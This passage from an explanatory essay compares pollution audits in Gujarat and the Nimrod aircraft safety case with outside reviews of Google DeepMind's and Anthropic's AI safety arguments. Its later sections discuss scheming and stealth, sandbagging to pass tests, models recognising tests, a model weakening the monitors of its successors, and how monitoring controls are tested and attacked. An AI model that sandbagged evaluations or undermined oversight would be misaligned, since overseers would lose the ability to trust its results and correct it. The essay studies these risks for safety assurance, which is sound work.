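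The Gujarat experiment supports taking both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the company while also checking the auditor's work. It did not test the change in payment alone, so people who cite it to show that AI companies should not pay their own assessors are claiming more than it can support. An AI industry that only set up a common fund to pay assessors would be copying just part of the treatment.

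Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform would cost about $1,300 per plant and bring benefits of $7,300. They warned that results might fade after two years, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator changed its system in 2015 and now requires random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

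### Measuring smoke and judging an AI control

A backcheck works because two people can measure the concentration of pollutants in smoke with the same equipment. The law sets a limit for that concentration, and the plant usually changes little in ten days. If the auditor's readings are always much lower than the backcheck's, the auditor needs to explain why.

Parts of an AI audit are like this. A second auditor could pull the same 25 changes to the gateway's list of destinations and look for the same approvals, and if the two auditors disagreed, one of them would probably have made a mistake. The agent's resistance to attack is much harder to check, because two skilled testers may find different weaknesses. If a tester finds none, the tester may have been lenient or unlucky, or there may be none to find. The firm may also have changed the model between the two tests.

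Paying testers for accuracy could do harm. If a tester's fee depended on agreeing with a second tester, both would have reason to run the same well-known attacks and ignore unusual ones. A client could instead pay for each successful attack that someone else can reproduce. That would reward finding faults, but the firm wants to show the bank a clean result, and this payment scheme wouldn't show whether such a result was honest.

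The problem is worse for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring this risk and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. Good scores on tests of a model's behaviour may only mean that training taught it to do well on those tests. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, since plants knew the date of each audit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment that day.

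Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the work and companies find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". Publishing evidence is a sensible substitute for backchecks where no second measurement exists. But readers still have to trust that the evaluator honestly reported what it saw, and in Gujarat the auditors' raw readings were themselves false.

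### Who pays for AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. The developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear across companies, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time, and Google DeepMind staff then rated the severity of what the models had done and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

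None of this shows that any finding is false. Outside evaluators may care more about their scientific reputations than about one client, and Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can improve audits even when the client pays. But nobody could have estimated how many of Gujarat's reports were false without repeating a sample of the measurements, and AI evaluations would need similar repeat testing.

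### What companies do with outside findings

Accurate findings prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs that AI companies act on evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models.

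They classed 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For each of those, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

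They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, but only one led to binding government action.

The 86% may include faults that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the outsiders who found them, so it isn't the share of findings that companies ignored. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the companies that did respond would have done nothing without the outside report. Still, a silent repair is of limited use to a relying party such as the bank, which can't tell it apart from no repair.

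The count also starts from published reports, so it leaves out findings that nobody published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that some evaluators' contracts contain exit clauses that let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Similarly, about three in ten Gujarat plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been especially likely not to file.

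Penalties probably explain part of the difference between the two cases. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas most of the AI findings went to companies that were free to decide how to respond. Requiring an audit by law doesn't solve this by itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

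A company's public response to a problem may still leave outsiders unable to check whether it was fixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with an OpenAI model that the company said it had addressed before release. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards). But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly test that version. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account.

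*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a remedy close to Gujarat's backchecks. A company would document how it responded to each finding and why, and send this to the outside verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it, to see whether the correction works or has broken anything else. The overseeing body would also receive the full findings, including the confidential parts, so the company could not settle a bad result privately with the verifier.

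## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

No single measurement can show that an aircraft or a power station is safe, so in several dangerous industries the organisation in charge has to write out its whole reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil companies adopted it after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", which makes the operator its first audience, ahead of the regulator. But the people who produced the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft worked mainly to get it accepted, and they missed the hazard that killed 14 people in 2006.

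### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides British military operators, warns that nobody can argue for such a claim until its terms are clear. People writing a safety case therefore have to specify the version of the aircraft, its equipment, and what crews will do with it and where. They then divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

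One of the manual's examples is the claim that aircrew are competent. The argument is that they have qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice and pass periodic assessments. Their logbooks are evidence of how often they fly only if the entries are up to date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month.

Goal Structuring Notation is a common way to draw these arguments. It uses "goal" for a claim and "solution" for a piece of evidence. Suppose the software firm wants to show the bank that its coding agent cannot leak customer records. A very small case might contain these boxes:

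| Element | Shape | Text in the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top goal | Rectangle | The agent cannot send the bank's records to an unapproved server. |
| Context | Rounded box | The current version of the agent, with its current tools, on the firm's own network. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each route by which data can leave the agent's workspace. |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | There are two such routes: the gateway and the software-download service. |
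| First subgoal | Rectangle | The gateway refuses every connection to an unlisted server. |
| Solution for the first subgoal | Circle | Results of 500 attempts to reach unlisted servers. |
| Second subgoal | Rectangle | The download service accepts no uploads. |
| Solution for the second subgoal | Circle | The service's settings, and a failed attempt to upload a file. |

Solid arrows lead from the top goal through the strategy to the two subgoals, and from each subgoal to its evidence. Hollow arrows connect the context to the top goal and the assumption to the strategy.

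A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes between undercutting and rebutting defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not adequately support the claim. For example, if the firm has replaced the gateway's software since the 500 attempts, the results are for a program it no longer runs. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a file leaving through the download service. A reviewer can also challenge the assumption. If the agent has an email tool, the records could leak by a third route even if both subgoals are true.

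### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method for building and judging safety cases. In many existing cases, the smaller claims make the main claim likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The software firm would have to turn its assumption about the two routes into a claim with its own evidence, such as a complete inventory of the agent's tools and network connections. Early in a project this evidence may not exist, so the writers can add a claim saying that something is missing and leave it visibly unsupported.

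The method also requires writers to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. For a claim c and evidence e, one popular measure is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Strong evidence scores close to 1, useless evidence scores about 0, and evidence against the claim has a negative score.

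Suppose the firm tells the bank that nobody noticed a leak last month. Such a report might be 99% likely if the agent cannot leak and 90% likely if it can, because leaks are rare and hard to notice. The score is only 0.05. If a skilled tester spends a week trying to get data out and fails, the two probabilities might be 95% and 20%, which gives a score of 0.65. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings of low, medium and high. Most of the benefit comes from having to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

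Bloomfield and Rushby also want a systematic search for defeaters and a written record of what it finds. One technique is to build a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. The writers then show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The case succeeds when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the method sets no numerical threshold for how much evidence is enough and leaves that judgement to people who know the system and its risks.

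### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. After it refuelled in mid-air, a fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

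The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's manufacturers had created the hazard in three stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. In that case, mechanics looking for broken parts would have found nothing wrong, and the best chance of finding the hazard was to study how the parts worked together.

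Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, was the customer and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

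BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's executive summary. The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was in both. Much of the completed analysis was also wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual shows:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had neither. |
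| The duct carried hot air only when the engines were starting. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

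Maintenance staff and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, could have corrected much of this, but none of them helped to write the case and few knew it existed. The only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

### How acceptance became the aim

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The open hazards did appear in its reports, but the project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

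A bank that reads only the opinion in a SOC 2 report makes the same mistake of treating the existence of a finished document as sufficient evidence.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the measure above, that record was weak evidence about this hazard. A safe aircraft would probably fly for 30 years without such a fire, but so might one with a rare and fatal flaw. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how they collected old design documents to show that it was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety.

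Money and workload probably made this worse. The ministry's logistics organisation had orders to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case. Finishing the case allowed BAE Systems to complete its contract and the project team to meet the new requirement, while finding a serious new hazard would have meant more work and perhaps grounded aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

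Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. The RAF had evidence of the danger before the accident, so this judgement does not rest on hindsight alone. During earlier refuelling, fuel had escaped and run back along the outside of the fuselage, and some re-entered through joints further aft. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

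### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, and that asking them for one encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that the gateway works will naturally collect examples of refused connections, while an engineer asked to get data out of the workspace will look for routes that bypass the gateway.

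A false claim in a safety case can also discourage further investigation. A reader who believes an automatic system will put out any fire has less reason to ask how a fire might start. Leveson also worries that the regulator may adopt the outlook of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them.

Some safety engineers doubt that confirmation bias is so strong. In a mailing-list reply to a summary of Leveson's view, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from it. A post in another discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both civil aviation rules and safety-case rules, and reports no sign of systematic bias among the assessors. These are the impressions of experienced people, but confirmation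 bias is hard to notice in oneself or in respected colleagues.

Leveson also says there is almost no evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that most safety activities lack such evidence. They reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. A fair test would compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed government rules, which can also lead to box-ticking. No one has tested safety cases with an equivalent of the Gujarat experiment, so the argument rests mainly on accidents like the Nimrod's and on professional experience.

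### Shorter cases and a search for faults

Haddon-Cave shared much of Leveson's diagnosis. He wrote that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that equipment was safe and did not examine the hazards that might make it unsafe. But he called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and recommended that the ministry keep them.

He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write the cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He said the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also said some consultants had padded their reports to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". He proposed the name "Risk Cases" to remind writers that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety. The ministry rejected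 risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, and its regulations still require an "Air System Safety Case".

A short safety case helps readers find the main hazards, but it does not make the writers look for them. Assurance 2.0 addresses that problem more directly. It would have treated the open hazards in the Nimrod case as unresolved defeaters, and nobody could properly have accepted the case until the writers had dealt with them or knowingly accepted the remaining risk. A team building a counter-case would have had to ask how fuel might reach a hot surface. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how outside reviewers have since used the method to find weaknesses in a Google DeepMind safety case.

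The two remedies conflict to some extent. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation drawings that were yards long and warned of "false comfort in complexity", but deductive steps and a record of every defeater make a case longer. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that clearer arguments let writers leave out evidence they would otherwise include "just in case". That may be true of a well-run project, but a method for finding defeaters still depends on people using it honestly. The Nimrod project team did not follow the safety management plan it already had, so it might not have followed another procedure either.

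### Who should write the case

The companies behind the Nimrod safety case were too distant from the aircraft's daily use and not independent enough. BAE Systems knew the original design but not how crews used the aircraft decades later, and it had a commercial interest in finishing the task. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent but did little checking. Nobody asked the RAF's own maintainers, who knew about the leaks.

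Writing safety cases in-house would help with the lack of knowledge. A senior railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". But the engineers who know a system best may be the least willing to say it is unsafe. They may have designed the faulty part, or worked near it for so long that they no longer see it as dangerous. Haddon-Cave found that earlier fuel leaks on the Nimrod had stopped causing alarm.

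Nuclear regulators deal with this by separating the writing of a safety case from the checking of it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the case, and says the case's main purpose is to help them manage the facility safely. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule that the operating organisation carries out the safety assessment and someone independent verifies it. British military aviation now has a similar arrangement. The person accountable for the risk of flying owns the case, operators and maintainers must take part, and an independent reviewer should be free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure.

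For the coding agent, the gateway's engineers would write the argument and use it to look for faults, and someone outside their chain of command would try to refute it. The same document could then help the firm prevent leaks and help the bank judge whether it had. But the reviewer would need enough time and skill to test the engineers' claims on the live system, because an outsider who checks only the paperwork can miss the same things as the people who wrote it. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors of railway safety cases tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

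## Outside reviews of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments

In 2024 two research groups, Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues, proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their most advanced models. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research programme, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic included them in their safety frameworks. Outsiders have since examined arguments from both companies. Google DeepMind's reviewers relied almost entirely on published papers, while METR, which reviewed Anthropic's arguments, read confidential versions.

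Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because safeguards would stop it. The AI Security Institute has drafted examples of both kinds, which it calls inability and control arguments. For the coding agent, an inability argument would be that the agent is not skilled enough to get around the gateway, and a control argument would be that the gateway blocks it however skilled it is.

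### Google DeepMind's inability argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro as used inside the company. They did not try to show that the model had good intentions. As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the argument has two premises:

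- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more of them. The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so severe harm will not happen. This conclusion follows if the premises are true. It would still hold if Google DeepMind were wrong about one of the two abilities, since lacking either is enough.

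The first premise relies on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. The second premise relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, using tasks meant to stand in for real situations. In Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the stealth challenges and two of the awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model was not capable enough to require stronger protections under Google's safety framework, and that it was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

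This argument adds no preventive control. If a later model gains the missing abilities, the argument fails and no mechanism replaces it. Google DeepMind allowed for this by limiting the argument to the model's immediate successors within four months. But Barrett and colleagues point out that planning, awareness of one's surroundings and an understanding of how other people think also make a model more useful, so the company is working to create the same abilities that its argument assumes the model lacks.

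The argument also depends on oversight more than its name suggests, because a model needs great stealth only if someone is watching it closely. The first premise therefore assumes that Google's staff oversee the model at least as well as they oversee each other.

### How the outsiders reviewed it

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, after six people had worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Robin Bloomfield is also a co-author of the review, so it is partly a demonstration of the method by people who favour it.

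The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then worked out what decision the case was meant to support and which system it covered. They drew their own model of that system with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work, and used it to trace ways the AI model could cause severe harm. They also weighed the test results, read the sources that Google DeepMind cited, listed defeaters for each step and built three counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

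Many of the problems the reviewers eventually described were among their doubts from the first reading. They also tried to weigh evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false, but this was less productive. It usefully made them examine the tests closely, but its outputs were "not directly useful". They chose not to publish numerical scores because the probabilities were too subjective and the test results overlapped.

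### Doubts about the tests

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the conclusion that it lacks them in real use.

One reason is that there were fewer distinct tests than the totals suggest. The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as about three, because nine checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a setting to finish its task. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that weighed against the claim, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

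The tests also mostly examined the model by itself and in single sessions. An agent in daily use has instructions, stored memories and tools, which can supply what the model lacks. For example, if an engineer gives the coding agent a document that explains how the firm monitors its gateway, the agent doesn't have to work this out.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a more awkward problem. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. A model able to sandbag would also have a reason to, because failing the tests gets it approved for use. An auditor reviewing an argument about scheming therefore has to consider whether the model is deceiving her, as well as whether its developer is, whereas an auditor testing a network gateway only has to consider deception by the firm.

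The reviewers doubt that testing from the outside could ever be enough by itself. For a system that could do severe harm, safety engineers typically want a failure chance of about one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion randomly chosen trials without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the auditor's clean sample. The formula doesn't apply directly to Google DeepMind's 16 tests, because they measured abilities and didn't count failures, but they clearly fall far short of that standard.

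### Doubts about oversight

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great harm, to challenge the comparison with employees. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because the people involved already had access to important systems and the usual checks failed.

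These examples are only partly convincing. Both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike update refutes the broad claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. A saboteur who could make such an update look like a mistake might not need to hide anything else.

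Google DeepMind also did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or what they would do if they found a problem. People may check a model's work less carefully than they would check a colleague's, because the model produces more than they can read and has usually been right before. The model may also help to write the monitoring software. The reviewers described how a misaligned model could slightly weaken the checks on its successors, months before any harm occurred. They rated the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

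### An unclear claim

The case's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", although the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

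*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the argument around a narrower example claim, that a Gemini 2.5 coding agent lacks the scheming ability needed to sabotage one company's code. This claim is easier to examine because a reviewer knows which agent, code and kind of harm to consider. Its defeaters still include sandbagging and the possibility that a model could do harm without situational awareness.

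### What limited contact prevented

Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. There was little other contact. Barrett and colleagues did not receive a description of the full system, a list of hazards or an account of the oversight arrangements, and they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had kept these documents private or never written them. They spent much of their time making substitutes. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

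The reviewers also could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, some of their criticism would be unfair, because they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, and an exploratory paper doesn't need a complete hazard log. They also praised the case for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, and the company for releasing the tests.

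The review allowed for only one round of criticism and appeared long after the four months the argument was meant to cover. That was too late to affect any decision about this safety case, though the review may help people write the next one.

### The objection from safety engineering

Barrett and colleagues argue in their third counter-case that nobody should approve a potentially dangerous system based only on tests of the finished product. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, made a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. Most AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because the developer could not find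 anything wrong with it.

In the older industries, engineers identify hazards first, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce the risk, and keep checking until the system is retired. The safety case explains this work. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, AI developers may produce "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision already made. The 2024 proposals justified safety cases partly by their record in dangerous industries, and that justification fails if AI developers write safety cases without using those industries' methods.

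Feakins and colleagues also give examples of what they consider misunderstandings. One AI safety case cites evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Haddon-Cave had proposed that risk cases replace safety cases. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to less capable AI systems, whereas Feakins and colleagues think culture becomes more important as systems become more capable.

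The papers they criticise already contain part of a reply. Clymer and colleagues chose to concentrate on deployment decisions and said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed what should happen over a system's whole life and acknowledged that it was still unclear what a safety case for advanced AI would look like. The technologies also differ. An engine maker can calculate how strong a blade has to be before making it, while an AI developer trains a model and then has to find out much of what it can do by testing. This makes a case based on design decisions harder to write, but developers can still record how they chose the training data, what they watched for during training and who could have stopped the release.

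Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for a different reason. He thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides therefore agree about much of the work, but Greenblatt's concern about reasoning, like Leveson's about confirmation bias, would apply even to a well-run safety case.

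### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic published a practice version of its risk reports in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The newest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers the situation up to 15 July. Its argument about misaligned models combines several kinds of claim:

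| Subject | What Anthropic claims |
| --- | --- |
| The models' abilities | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. |
| The models' goals | Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. Expected harm from missed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. The risk that someone deliberately engineered misalignment is low. |
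| Controls | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to mitigate it from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. |
| Completeness | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur. |

Google DeepMind's argument would fail if its model had both abilities. Anthropic admits that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, but its safeguards would still support its argument. Some of these are detective controls, such as software that reviews models' actions afterwards. Others are preventive, such as isolated workspaces, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block certain actions.

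The controls are weakest against a model that is misaligned in every context without Anthropic knowing. In this case, the argument depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in training models adversarially, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence, and "very unlikely" on all four combined.

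This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 30% chance of missing a severely misaligned model. The chance that all four miss it is less than 1% if they are independent, but might be close to 30% if one cause could mislead them all. One possible common cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. That could distort both the current tests and Anthropic's impression of earlier models.

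*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) as "low", but with less conviction than before, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A reviewer who checks only the reasoning could easily miss such a gap, so an argument that relies on a control needs regular evidence that the control is working.

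### What METR could see

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, with different access each time. METR's publication list includes reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated R&D, but none of the section on chemical and biological weapons.

| Review published | Anthropic's argument | Material METR used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews |
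| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, in the February 2026 report | Additional non-public material, some of it from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D, in the August 2026 report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

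METR had much more to work with than Barrett and colleagues did. It could ask what a sentence meant and compare the published argument with the confidential one. But except where it saw internal data, it was still mostly judging evidence that Anthropic had selected and described. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested the controls more directly than reading about them.

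### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was more critical of some later arguments.

METR reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but suggested more analysis in some places. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version. METR expected the rest of that version to match the March revision, and published its reviews of both drafts so that readers could compare them.

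The disagreement over automated R&D was sharper. Anthropic had argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one in May. The updated review took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, but METR kept its objection. It was objecting to the quality of the argument, not finding that the risk was high.

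By August, Anthropic was describing the risk as "low". On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

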